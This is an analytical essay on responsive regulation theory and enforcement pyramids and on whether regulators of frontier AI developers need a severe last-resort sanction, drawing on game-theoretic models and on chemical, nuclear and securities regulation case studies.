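# Responsive regulation of frontier AI when regulators lack a severe last-resort sanction

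## What the enforcement pyramid is and why it has a severe sanction at the top

Responsive regulation is the theory that a regulator should start with persuasion and move to harsher measures only if the firm does not respond. It grew out of the work of agencies that oversee businesses, such as mine inspectorates and environmental regulators, which regularly have to decide whether to talk to a firm or punish it. The theory holds that persuasion works partly because firms know the regulator can impose a severe sanction if it fails. It is unclear whether any regulator has such a sanction for the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

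*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gave the theory its standard form. Braithwaite had spent years interviewing executives and watching inspectors in nursing homes and coal mines. In a long-running dispute, most scholars of regulation thought that corporations obey the law only when they face tough penalties, while most working regulators thought that gentle persuasion was enough. Ayres and Braithwaite thought each side was right about some firms some of the time. Firms that care only about money will exploit an agency that always persuades, and an agency that always punishes will alienate firms that wanted to behave well. Regulators therefore need to work out when to persuade and when to punish.

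*Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, a later article on how the public reacts to their model, describes it as arguably the most influential one in regulatory enforcement in recent years. In *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas*, Ivec and Valerie Braithwaite (2015) list dozens of agencies and government reviews that have drawn on the model, including the Australian Taxation Office and Britain's communications regulator. They worked from the agencies' own public documents, though, and warn that some agencies may have endorsed the theory without practising it.

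### The pyramid of sanctions

An enforcement pyramid is a ranked set of sanctions, with persuasion at the wide base and the harshest, rarest sanction at the top. The width of each layer shows the share of enforcement that happens there. An imaginary coal mine with poor ventilation can illustrate the six layers in Ayres and Braithwaite's example.

The inspector first talks to the mine's manager, explains the danger and asks for a repair. This step is persuasion, and most cases end there. If the manager does nothing, the agency sends a warning letter. If the letter fails, the agency imposes a civil penalty, which costs the company money but involves no criminal conviction. The next step is criminal prosecution. If the company still does not fix the ventilation, the agency suspends its licence or shuts the mine, so that the mine earns nothing until the company complies. At the top, the agency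 revokes the licence for good. This is the apex sanction, which is the harshest in the pyramid and stops the firm's activity.

A regulator escalates when it moves from a milder sanction to a harsher one because a firm has not complied. It must also de-escalate. Once the mine repairs its ventilation, the agency drops its threats and cooperates again, so that the company gains something by reforming. The regulator chooses its next step mainly by how the firm has responded so far, and only secondarily by how grave the offence was. Braithwaite (2005) argues in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics* that even when a nuclear plant's operator flouts safety obligations and puts thousands of lives at risk, the regulator should normally begin with dialogue, and skip it only for compelling reasons.

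The top two layers of this pyramid assume a licensing system, in which companies need government permission before they can carry out an activity. A regulator would need some other legal power to stop a company that needs no licence. Ayres and Braithwaite cared about the form of the pyramid and expected its content to vary by industry. They wrote that their six layers might suit workplace safety or nursing homes but would not suit banking. An AI regulator without a licensing system could therefore still have a complete pyramid if it had another sanction at the top that could halt a developer's work.

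### The pyramid of strategies

Besides the pyramid of sanctions, which covers what an agency does to one firm that has broken a rule, Ayres and Braithwaite drew a pyramid of strategies for whole industries. It covers how much freedom the state leaves an industry to write and police its own rules.

Self-regulation is at the base of the pyramid. The state settles the goal with the industry and lets firms work out how to reach it, which is the cheapest arrangement for taxpayers and companies if firms do not abuse it. If they do, the state moves up to enforced self-regulation, and then to command regulation, where the government writes the rules itself. Command regulation has two layers, a lower one in which officials may choose whether to punish a violation and an upper one in which they must. Ayres and Braithwaite compare mandatory punishment to an army burning the bridges behind it, because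 giving up the option to back down shows that officials intend to punish.

Under enforced self-regulation, which resembles what several governments have considered for AI, each company writes a set of rules for its own circumstances. The agency approves them or sends them back as too weak. An independent compliance group inside the company then enforces the rules, and its head must tell the agency whenever management overrules the group. Failing to report this would be a crime. Breaking the approved rules would also be an offence, even though the company wrote them.

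The case for leaving so much to companies is that they often know more than the government does. Braithwaite visited an Australian subsidiary of an American drug company where three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance notice. But Ayres and Braithwaite recognized that a company able to regulate itself well may not be willing to, so they wanted the state to be ready to enforce the company's rules.

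The threat at the top of this pyramid applies to every firm in the industry. One company's reckless behavior can lead to command regulation of its competitors too, so trade associations have a reason to restrain their members. The threat is also slower and less certain than a fine, because a legislature usually has to carry it out.

### The benign big gun

Ayres and Braithwaite use the phrase "benign big gun" for a regulator with very severe powers that it seldom needs to use. The idea came from a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky. They sorted the agencies by how they enforced the law and found one group that had enormous powers but almost never used them and hardly ever prosecuted anyone. The Australian Broadcasting Tribunal, for example, could revoke a station's licence, but observers called its method "regulation by raised eyebrows". The Reserve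 Bank could take over banks, and oil and gas regulators could halt production on a rig at huge cost.

Ayres and Braithwaite argued that the more severe the sanction at the top of the pyramid, the more of its work an agency can do by persuasion. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, an early statement of the theory, Braithwaite made the converse claim that removing the top of the pyramid makes both self-regulation and persuasion less likely to succeed.

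The Australian study gives only limited support for that claim. It showed that some agencies with great powers had a gentle manner, but, as Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged, it did not measure whether those agencies achieved their goals. An agency that never uses its powers may be feared, or it may be timid. Braithwaite has since narrowed the claim, arguing in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014) that it is false in important contexts when the sanction at the peak is violent, so greater severity does not always help. The 1992 book also called for legal caps on the maximum sanction and a right of appeal to independent courts.

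An apex sanction serves two purposes, deterrence and incapacitation. Deterrence works on firms that weigh what they would gain by breaking a rule against the penalty they expect, and comply when the penalty looks bigger. A large enough fine can deter such a firm as well as a shutdown can. Incapacitation means taking away a firm's ability to do the harmful thing, regardless of what the firm wants, and a fine generally cannot do that.

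Regulators need a way to incapacitate a company when dialogue fails and then penalties fail too. In his 2005 paper, Braithwaite suggests that perhaps the most common reason for this is incompetence, meaning that the managers do not know how to comply. Higher fines will not give a nuclear plant manager the engineering knowledge the job requires. Someone has to remove that manager, and if the company's whole management is not up to the task, the company has to lose its licence. Penalties can also fail because some offences are so profitable that no realistic penalty outweighs the gain, or because the owners refuse to give in. Nursing home regulators told Braithwaite about owners who so resented the government's demands that they lost their businesses rather than comply, though he never met one himself.

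Incompetence may be the most relevant of these cases for AI, because the methods for controlling advanced models are still immature. A developer could want to make a model safe and be unable to. Penalties might persuade it to stop and wait, but if it wrongly believed that its safeguards worked, only an order to stop would help. Any substitute for a statutory shutdown power therefore has to deter developers and also be able to stop those that deterrence doesn't. A substitute that only makes harm expensive, such as an award of damages, can at most deter.

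### Why enforcement starts at the base and needs a middle

Regulators keep severe sanctions in reserve partly because punishment takes time and money for lawyers and hearings. Ayres and Braithwaite write that a mining inspectorate that prefers to punish will "spend more time in court than in mines". Punishment can also make firms less cooperative. Managers who think of themselves as responsible take offence when an inspector treats them as crooks, and some stop volunteering information. Companies look for loopholes, and when the government writes more detailed rules to close them, the companies look for new ones. Ayres and Braithwaite add that persuasion matters most in industries where technology changes faster than officials can revise the rules, which closely describes AI.

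They also drew on psychology. In more than 50 studies, rewards or surveillance that people found controlling tended to weaken their own motivation once the pressure was gone. Much of this research involved children and college students, so it may not apply to corporations. The evidence from nursing homes is more relevant. Even in places where inspectors never took legal action, for-profit homes often agreed to expensive improvements. When asked why, managers said that it was the law or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed. Persuasion can therefore achieve something without the threat of sanctions, but it is unclear how much and with which firms.

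Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that about 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would probably obey, but only if the dishonest 5 per cent faced a credible threat, meaning a sanction that firms believe the regulator is able and willing to impose. Ayres and Braithwaite repeat these figures, which are one administrator's impression. The figures also describe an economy with a vast number of firms, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and a single evader among them could do a great deal of damage.

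The middle layers are also there to make the regulator's threats credible. Many agencies have only one serious power, to withdraw a licence, and Ayres and Braithwaite thought this a weak position. For example, taking a television station off the air is so drastic that no government will do it for an ordinary offence, and the station can ignore the threat because it knows this.

They illustrate the problem with five offences of rising seriousness, A to E, and a law that provides only two penalties, which fit offences C and D. Offences A and B go unpunished because the public would consider either penalty too harsh. The penalty for offence E is too light, so a bold enough company may find the offence profitable. Adding penalties to suit A, B and E lets the regulator respond proportionately to each step the firm takes. It also gives the agency room to bluff, because a firm facing six sanctions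 has to guess which of them the agency could actually deliver, rather than just whether it would dare to use a single one.

The Broadcasting Tribunal was one of the benign big guns, yet the book's own example of a threat that nobody believes is putting a station off the air. In 1987 the Tribunal's chairman said publicly that gaps in its legislation had made it "a toothless tiger". A benign big gun and an agency with an unusable power can look identical on paper, but they differ in what firms expect the agency to do.

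### Frontier developers and their own rules

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each of these three has a safety framework, its own written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the frameworks define levels of dangerous capability, and a model that reaches one triggers stronger security and tighter controls on its release. Governments have built on this self-regulation more than they have replaced it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) found that many of the rules for frontier models centred on transparency and reporting, alongside "a surprising degree of self-regulation" by companies. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give good reasons for this approach in *From Principles to Rules*, arguing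 that developers are best placed to devise new safety practices and that regulators lack expertise and information. But they also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. If that is right, a developer will sometimes have reason to weaken its framework or depart from it, and a regulator that objects will need more than persuasion.

Events in 2026 complicate the common claim that no regulator holds an apex sanction over frontier developers. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to restrict, withdraw or recall AI models, and in June a US export order took two leading models offline for everyone. Both show that a government can have the means to take a model off the market. Either would work as an apex sanction in Ayres and Braithwaite's sense only if a regulator could use it as the last step against a developer that had ignored milder sanctions, and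 if developers believed the regulator might use it.

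## How the top sanction affects compliance lower down

Ayres and Braithwaite thought that the possibility of losing its licence affects how a firm responds to an inspector's phone call, even though that sanction is several steps away. They took much of their reasoning from game theory.

### Scholz's enforcement game

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, modelled regulation as a game between one firm and one agency. In each round, the firm either complies or evades. The agency either cooperates, by overlooking trivial breaches and accepting cheaper ways for the firm to meet the same goal, or punishes, by inspecting closely and enforcing every rule to the letter. Each side chooses before it knows the other's choice.

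Scholz drew rough figures for two of the four outcomes from pollution cases in California. In one district, a firm and its agency cooperated. The firm changed its production process at a cost of perhaps $2 million a year, and emissions fell by an estimated 100 tons, more than the legally required equipment would have achieved. In another district, a firm and its agency fought in court over a similar rule. That firm's costs probably exceeded $3 million a year, and emissions fell by 75 tons at best. Scholz made up figures for the other two outcomes. A firm that deceived a trusting agency might spend $1 million and cut 50 tons. If a firm cooperated but the agency insisted on the required equipment as well, the firm might spend $4 million and cut 125 tons.

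If the firm and the agency meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency gets an extra 25 tons by punishing, whatever the other does. So they end up in court, although both would have preferred to cooperate. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the firm's payoffs in common textbook numbers, where higher is better.

| | Agency cooperates | Agency punishes |
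|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Reward, R = 3 | Sucker's payoff, S = 0 |
| Firm evades | Temptation, T = 5 | Punishment, P = 1 |

Cooperation becomes possible when the agency and the firm meet repeatedly. Under the tit-for-tat strategy, the agency cooperates at first and then copies the firm's previous move. A firm that evades gets T once, and then the agency punishes it. If the firm goes back to complying, the agency cooperates again one round later.

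Whether this threat works depends on how much the firm cares about later rounds. The discount factor, d, measures this on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round, and it combines ordinary impatience with the chance that there will be no next round. A firm that always complies gets R every time, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A firm that always evades gets T once and P from then on, worth T + dP/(1 − d). A firm could also alternate between evading and complying, which earns it T and S in turn and is worth (T + dS)/(1 − d²). Comparing these totals shows that steady compliance is the firm's best reply to a tit-for-tat agency if d is at least the larger of

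(T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S).

Scholz relied here on the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who had shown that if neither constant evasion nor alternating between evasion and compliance beats constant compliance, no other strategy does.

With the payoffs in the table, the two ratios are 2/4 and 2/3, so the firm complies if d is at least about 0.67. If the agency loses its harsher sanctions and P rises from 1 to 2.5, the first ratio becomes 2/2.5 and the threshold rises to 0.8. If P reached 3, a firm would do as well fighting the agency as cooperating with it, and the threshold would be 1, which no firm with any impatience could meet. Scholz put d at about 0.8 for an average industrial corporation, based on a 20 per cent cost of capital. That firm complies comfortably when P is 1 and is on the edge of evading when P is 2.5.

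This is the basic case for a severe top sanction, but more severity doesn't always help. Any value of P up to 2 gives the same threshold of 0.67. In that range, alternation is the more tempting way to cheat, and the gap between R and S deters it. An agency whose punishment is already harsh enough to bring P down to 2 would gain nothing on this measure by lowering P further.

Getting a firm to comply again after it has evaded is also harder than keeping it compliant. A tit-for-tat agency punishes in the round after an evasion even if the firm has resumed complying, so the firm must accept S once before it can return to R. For the firm, this is better than evading forever only if d is at least (P − S)/(R − S), which is 0.33 when P is 1 and 0.83 when P is 2.5. Under the weaker punishment (P = 2.5), a firm with a d of 0.82 would comply from the start, but if it ever evaded, it would keep evading.

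Slow detection has much the same effect as weak punishment. If the agency needs two years to discover an evasion instead of one, the effective d of Scholz's average firm falls to 0.64 (0.8 squared), and the firm evades even when P is 1. Firms close to bankruptcy care little about future rounds. Even a rich frontier developer might behave the same way if it believed that the next few months would decide which company led the industry.

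### Why the gap between sanctions matters

In a second example, about workplace safety, Scholz started with no fines. A strict agency could only inspect more thoroughly and force the firm to fix what it found. Under a lenient agency, the firm's costs were $9,000 if it evaded and $9,400 if it complied; under a strict one, they were $9,800 and $10,000. The threshold for d was again 0.67, so most firms would comply simply to avoid the expense of close supervision.

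Scholz then varied the example. The threshold fell to 0.23 when the lenient agency let firms use methods that were 10 per cent cheaper. It fell to 0.24 when Scholz instead introduced an expected sanction of $1,000, reduced by $150 for complying and by $450 under lenient enforcement. A modest reward for cooperation therefore did about as much as a sanction. The second result depended only on the two discounts, so an agency that doubled the sanction but kept the same discounts would gain no extra compliance from firms deciding whether to cooperate.

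Ayres and Braithwaite's claim that a more severe top sanction lets an agency do more by persuasion therefore holds only if the severity widens the difference between how the agency treats firms that cooperate and firms that don't. Scholz accepted that a higher maximum leaves more room for such a difference, but the agency still has to create it. Closer monitoring can even backfire. When Scholz assumed that inspectors had become better at finding problems in cooperative firms but not in evasive ones, the threshold rose from 0.67 to 0.92, because freedom from scrutiny had been part of the reward for cooperating.

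Compliance also depends on the agency's incentives. In the pollution example, punishing gains the agency 25 tons more than cooperating in any single round. If its officials valued the industry's political support for a lenient agency as much as 26 tons, they would cooperate whatever the firm did, and the firm would evade every time. Giving those officials the power to close the plant would not change the firm's behavior, because they would not use it.

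### From tit-for-tat to the pyramid

Scholz arrived at tit-for-tat by assuming that firms care only about cost. Braithwaite had reached the same strategy by interviewing managers who wanted to do the right thing. It suits both kinds of manager because it doesn't give conscientious managers cause for resentment or let calculating ones profit from cheating. Ayres and Braithwaite thought the best reason to trust the strategy was that rival views of human motives both supported it.

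Ayres and Braithwaite thought Scholz's model was too static because it treated the punishment payoff as a fixed number. In practice, the payoff depends on what prosecutors, courts and politicians will support in a given case. The pyramid replaces Scholz's single punishment with a series of increasingly severe ones, so a firm that could live with the sanction it faces now also has to consider the next one.

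Penalties that grow with each refusal also give firms a reason to settle early. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin, who showed that a rational firm will often hold out even when complying would cost it less than the penalty. Agencies negotiate, so by waiting the firm at least postpones its costs and may win concessions. Waiting benefits the firm only if the penalty stays the same in the meantime.

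Tit-for-tat does little when the agency and the firm will meet only once. Ayres and Braithwaite's example is a foreigner who commits a single customs offence and leaves the country. If the agency begins with persuasion, a profit-seeking offender in that position will always cheat. Some decisions by AI developers are close to this one-time case. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall downloaded copies, so an agency that responds only in the next round is too late to prevent the harm.

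### When a single threat is enough

In a one-off decision, a firm that cares only about money complies if its gain from evasion is no more than the chance of detection, times the chance that the regulator then uses the sanction, times what the sanction would cost the firm.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would gain $200 million by releasing a model before completing a legally required safety test, and that the regulator has a 50 per cent chance of finding out. If the only sanction is a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is at most $500,000, and the developer releases the model. Now suppose the regulator can also suspend the developer's operations, which would cost the developer $1 billion. The expected penalty from suspension is $500 million multiplied by the chance that the regulator orders it after finding the breach. That chance has to be at least 40 per cent for the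 expected penalty to reach $200 million.

A sanction five times as large as the gain would therefore fail to deter if the developer thought the regulator would use it only one time in three. Deterrence would be weaker still if breaches were harder to detect. If only 20 per cent of breaches were detected, the regulator would have to be certain to suspend the developer, and at lower detection rates even certain suspension would not deter.

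A sanction in the middle of the pyramid makes the top one easier to rely on. Suppose detection is back at 50 per cent, and the regulator would also impose a $300 million fine in 80 per cent of the cases it detects. The fine adds $120 million to the expected penalty. The suspension now has to supply only the remaining $80 million, so a 16 per cent chance of its use would be enough. This quantifies Ayres and Braithwaite's warning that an agency with a single drastic power has to be more willing to use it when it has less beneath it.

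The chance that a top sanction will be used can be very small. Stansbury (2021), in *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA*, counted 10 criminal convictions for breaches of federal minimum wage and overtime rules between 2005 and 2016, while the US Department of Labor identified nearly 3,000 wilful violations in the same period. Most violators paid relatively small penalties, so Stansbury concluded that the system could deter only firms that thought detection very likely.

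### The deterrence trap

Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, pointed out that larger fines can make up for rare detection only up to the limit of what a firm can pay, a problem he called the deterrence trap. A firm that would gain $1 million from a violation and has a 25 per cent chance of being caught needs to face a fine of $4 million to be deterred. At an 8 per cent chance, the fine would have to be $12.5 million. If the firm has only $10 million in total, raising the fine above that amount adds nothing to the threat.

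The trap matters most where violations are profitable and easy to hide. Coffee thought price-fixing was easier to uncover than most corporate crime because it involves several companies and many people know about it. A safety violation can stay inside one firm, where the people involved may tell themselves they made a judgement call. A developer that cut short its own testing of a model would be in a similar position. The largest developers could pay far bigger fines than Coffee's $10 million company, but they may also gain more from a breach.

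Shutting the company down does not solve the deterrence trap, because closure cannot cost the owners more than the company is worth. If Coffee's $10 million company had an 8 per cent chance of detection and was certain to lose everything if caught, its expected loss would be $800,000, less than the $1 million it would gain. Closure can, however, stop the company from offending again. Coffee wanted prosecutors to pursue executives as well as the corporation, partly because only individuals can go to prison.

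Severe penalties also hurt people who did nothing wrong, such as shareholders, and Coffee expected judges to hold back for that reason. In *Clockwork Corporations*, Diamantis (2018) described a similar problem among American prosecutors, who increasingly offer agreements that defer charges because current law makes it hard to punish many corporations formally without putting them out of business. He concluded that corporations are punished too little. In the one-off calculation, making the sanction more severe has lowered the chance of its use, so the expected penalty can fall.

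### Stricter treatment for firms with a bad record

*Regulatory Dealing* reports that firms complied with US environmental rules a significant portion of the time, even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it observed and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of complying. In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation that does not require large fines.

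In Harrington's model, the agency sorts firms into two groups. Firms in the lenient group face rare inspections and light fines, while those in the strict group face more frequent inspections and higher fines. A firm caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict one, and a firm that passes an inspection in the strict group has some chance of moving back. A firm deciding whether to comply therefore has to consider both the fine it might pay now and which group it will be in later.

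*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) uses a version of the model in which the agency inspects 20 per cent of the lenient group each period and fines violators 50. It inspects half of the strict group and fines violators 300. If compliance costs a firm in the strict group 200 per period, the firm would cheat in a one-off decision, because its expected fine is only 150. But if each inspection it passes gives it a 90 per cent chance of returning to the lenient group, and it values each future period at 90 per cent of the one before, complying until it gets out and then cheating again costs about 880 in total. Cheating forever costs 1,500, so the firm complies while it is in the strict group.

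This result depends on the firm's chance of leaving the strict group. If the chance of return after a passed inspection drops from 90 to 10 per cent, with fines and inspection rates unchanged, the cost of complying in the strict group rises to about 1,740, and the firm cheats. This supports Ayres and Braithwaite's insistence that a regulator should de-escalate when a firm reforms.

Harrington's scheme gets only partial compliance, though. The firm in the example cheats whenever it is in the lenient group, where it spends about 70 per cent of its time. That may be acceptable for many kinds of pollution, where the total over several years is what matters. It would be a poor result for harm that a single violation could cause, which is the kind of risk frontier developers' safety frameworks are supposed to address.

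Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students at Purdue University, who decided in each round whether to comply or violate and earned real money. For the case just described, the theory predicts no compliance in the lenient group and full compliance in the strict one. The actual rates were 11 and 63 per cent. The students responded to the incentives in the predicted direction, but less strongly than people who calculated their payoffs perfectly would have. A company with lawyers and accountants might calculate better.

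Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, also criticized the model on theoretical grounds, showing that Harrington's results depend heavily on all firms being identical and on the agency knowing their compliance costs, and may not hold otherwise. *Regulatory Dealing* explains the same puzzle differently, with the agency tolerating violations in some areas in exchange for better compliance in others. In both explanations, an agency with small fines can get more compliance than those fines alone would produce, without needing the power to shut anyone down.

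### Does the pyramid unravel without a top?

One could argue that each layer of an enforcement pyramid gets its force from the layer above, so a pyramid without a severe top sanction fails at every level. If a fine is the harshest sanction available, a firm that has decided to ignore it knows that nothing worse will follow. The threat of a fine would then give the firm no reason to heed a warning letter, and without an effective warning letter, the firm would have no reason to listen to an inspector.

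This goes further than Braithwaite's claim that persuasion is less likely to succeed without a top sanction, and it holds only if lower sanctions cannot deter on their own. Many can. A fine costs the firm money whether or not a shutdown could follow, and if the firm refuses to pay, a court can usually seize its assets. In the invented example above, if the regulator imposed a $500 million fine in 90 per cent of detected cases, the expected penalty would be $225 million. That exceeds the $200 million gain, so the developer would comply even if the regulator had no power to suspend it.

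Lower sanctions can also take little enforcement effort to maintain. Shimshack and Ward (2018) found that under the US Clean Water Act, an additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators instead of frequent ones. This was because infrequent violators seldom broke the rules, not because they feared punishment more. Regulators therefore seldom had to carry out the threat and could cover many more firms with the same effort.

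A harsher upper layer can still improve behavior below it. Blundell (2019), in *When Threats Become Credible*, studied an unexpected change in Florida, where regulators raised penalties for industrial plants with "priority violations". All of the state's plants then cut their emissions and improved their compliance, including those not yet subject to the higher penalties. This is good evidence that firms respond to sanctions higher up the pyramid before they face them. But the upper layer in Florida was a larger penalty, so the case supports having a harsher sanction in reserve without showing that it has to be a shutdown.

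Firms also comply for reasons that have little to do with sanctions. Braithwaite and Brent Fisse interviewed executives at large corporations that had been through public scandals, and found that they valued their own and their company's reputation for its own sake, even where the scandal had not hurt profits. Ayres and Braithwaite also describe a pharmaceutical company that kept fairly high standards in a country with effectively no drug regulation, which an executive attributed to concern for people's health. Compliance is also sometimes profitable. Watson (2025) interprets American workplace safety enforcement by assuming that plants try to follow the rules they believe to be profitable, so the regulator needs fines only for the other rules.

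Professional norms can probably do more to replace sanctions when the people in an industry agree with the rules. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* proposes that even tit-for-tat succeeds only to the extent that regulators can keep the law in line with the moral views of those they regulate. This hypothesis is plausible for AI, since researchers may insist on a safety test they think is important without any threat from outside, but may help their employer get around one they think is pointless.

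Fear of future law is a more awkward counterexample. As the pyramid of strategies implies, an industry may restrain its own members to avoid stricter regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite add that such threats leave much room for bluff, since nobody can work out how likely or how costly the new law would be. An industry can therefore behave well with no apex sanction on the books, but its good behavior still depends on a severe measure that the legislature has yet to pass, and it may not last if firms conclude that the legislature will never act. Some firms may even welcome stricter rules. Cason and Gangadharan mention the theory that a company may comply to encourage regulators to set higher standards for the whole industry, which would raise its rivals' costs.

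The unravelling argument is therefore wrong about most firms most of the time, but it holds for a firm that gains more from a violation than any available fine would cost it, or that expects to be gone before the penalty arrives. Once such a firm has ignored the harshest fine, a regulator without an apex sanction has nothing left to try. The same is true when a firm wants to comply but lacks the competence.

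Such a firm can also change how its competitors behave. Scholz assumed that firms occasionally review how they deal with regulators and tend to copy competitors whose approach has worked better. This spreads compliance, or evasion, depending on which has worked better. Frontier developers watch each other's releases closely. If one of them skipped a required test, reached the market first and paid a fine it could easily afford, the others would know and would have a commercial reason to do the same.

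## Industries where the top sanction was missing, unused or too severe to use

In the 1990s, the American chemical industry tried to regulate itself with no real way to punish members that cheated. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Polls suggested that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered along with careless ones. In 1989, the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

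### A chemical industry programme without sanctions

Responsible Care's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much. Companies also graded their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check the grades. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. Antitrust law limited the other penalties that competitors could impose on each other. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Frontier AI developers' safety frameworks are similar in that each developer sets its own thresholds and does much of its own testing.

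King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked anyway. It might have, because companies could embarrass laggards at the association's meetings, adopt new values from the codes, or learn cheaper ways to cut pollution from each other. But the programme might also have attracted polluters that wanted membership to make them look respectable.

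The data came from a federal database where American factories report their emissions of certain toxic chemicals. The sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme took effect. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, and they owned roughly a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, because a pound of phosgene does far more harm than a pound of food colouring. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year. A plant that emitted more than this counted as dirtier than its peers. They scored each firm by averaging across its plants, weighted by size, and measured improvement mainly by the change in that score from one year to the next.

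Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that compared each firm only with itself over time, but few firms joined or left during those years, so that test had few changes in membership to analyse. King and Lenox therefore warned against concluding that membership made firms worse, but they were more confident that it had not made them better.

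The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990 only among non-members, while members continued at about their earlier pace. One possible explanation is that the programme drew the attention of campaigners and customers to the companies outside it.

The study looked only at emissions, but the codes also covered matters such as worker safety and emergency planning. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Every plant in the sample still had to obey environmental law, so the study shows how little a voluntary programme added to existing regulation, not what happens when an industry faces no sanctions. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham 1994), an earlier study for Australia's Criminology Research Council, also found that Responsible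 Care suffered from collective-action problems, in which each firm gains from the industry's good name whether or not it helps to earn it.

The industry later changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King argues in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and often use outsiders to check compliance.

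### Nuclear self-regulation with a regulator behind it

American nuclear power companies faced both outside checks and a government threat. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and press the weaker ones to improve. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) describes the result as a surprising success. The companies were hostages of each other because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

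Rees relied on well over one hundred interviews, which can explain how INPO worked but not how safe the plants would have been without it. King and Lenox thought INPO had three advantages over Responsible Care: it dealt with fewer companies, government regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could punish a plant that ignored its peers.

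The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the threat of government sanctions mattered to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulator. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert has compiled a chronology of the case, mostly from press reports and official documents. In December 1985, INPO found that the plant's performance was still declining and listed 431 shortcomings. The following month, INPO's president, Zack Pate, warned the chairman of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant, in a letter that standards were unacceptably low and would not improve until the chairman personally acknowledged the need for change.

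The company did not change enough. In June 1986, the NRC fined it $200,000, doubling the original amount because of its record. The NRC's judgement of the plant was inconsistent. In an annual report that same month, it praised the operators as well qualified, but a month later it told a congressional committee that Peach Bottom was among the ten most hazardous plants in the country. On 31 March 1987, the NRC shut the plant indefinitely because operators had been sleeping on duty, playing video games and having paper-ball fights.

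Closing the plant did not immediately fix its management. INPO returned in October 1987 and found little sign that the company had held senior managers to account. In January 1988, Pate criticized a reorganization plan that left the same ineffective people in key positions. The company's president resigned the next month, and the chairman retired in April. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989, just over two years after closing it.

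Pate's criticisms were much the same in 1986 and 1988, but only the later ones led to executives losing their jobs. By then the company was losing money every day its reactors were shut down, and it needed the NRC's permission to restart them. Press reports put the total cost of the shutdown at $250 million to $300 million, while the fine the NRC proposed in August 1988 was $1.25 million. The shutdown also removed the immediate danger while the company looked for better managers, which a fine could not have done. Other pressures may have contributed to the executives' departures, since Pennsylvania's utility regulator had also ordered the company to cut its rates.

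The NRC was less firm at other times. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* compares the 1987 shutdown with a later case at the same plant, in which managers knew that security guards were sleeping on duty. In 2008 the NRC responded with a finding that the group considered a lighter punishment than a library fine. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, by the American watchdog group POGO, quotes a senior NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure when it did not have to. The nuclear case supports having a shutdown power behind self-regulation, but it doesn't show that the NRC used that power consistently.

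### A securities regulator that preferred to negotiate

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) had serious powers over banks and other financial firms. It could suspend or revoke licences, ban people from the industry and take companies to court. In 2018, a royal commission led by the former judge Kenneth Hayne investigated widespread misconduct in the industry and asked why ASIC had not done more to stop it.

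ASIC began 1,102 proceedings between January 2008 and May 2018, according to figures from Hayne's interim report reprinted in ifa's *ASIC the best deal maker in town*. More than half were administrative actions, a category that includes bans and the loss of licences, but only ten of the proceedings were against major banks. The agency that supervises the banks' financial soundness never went to court, according to Money Management's *Regulators failed to stop misconduct*.

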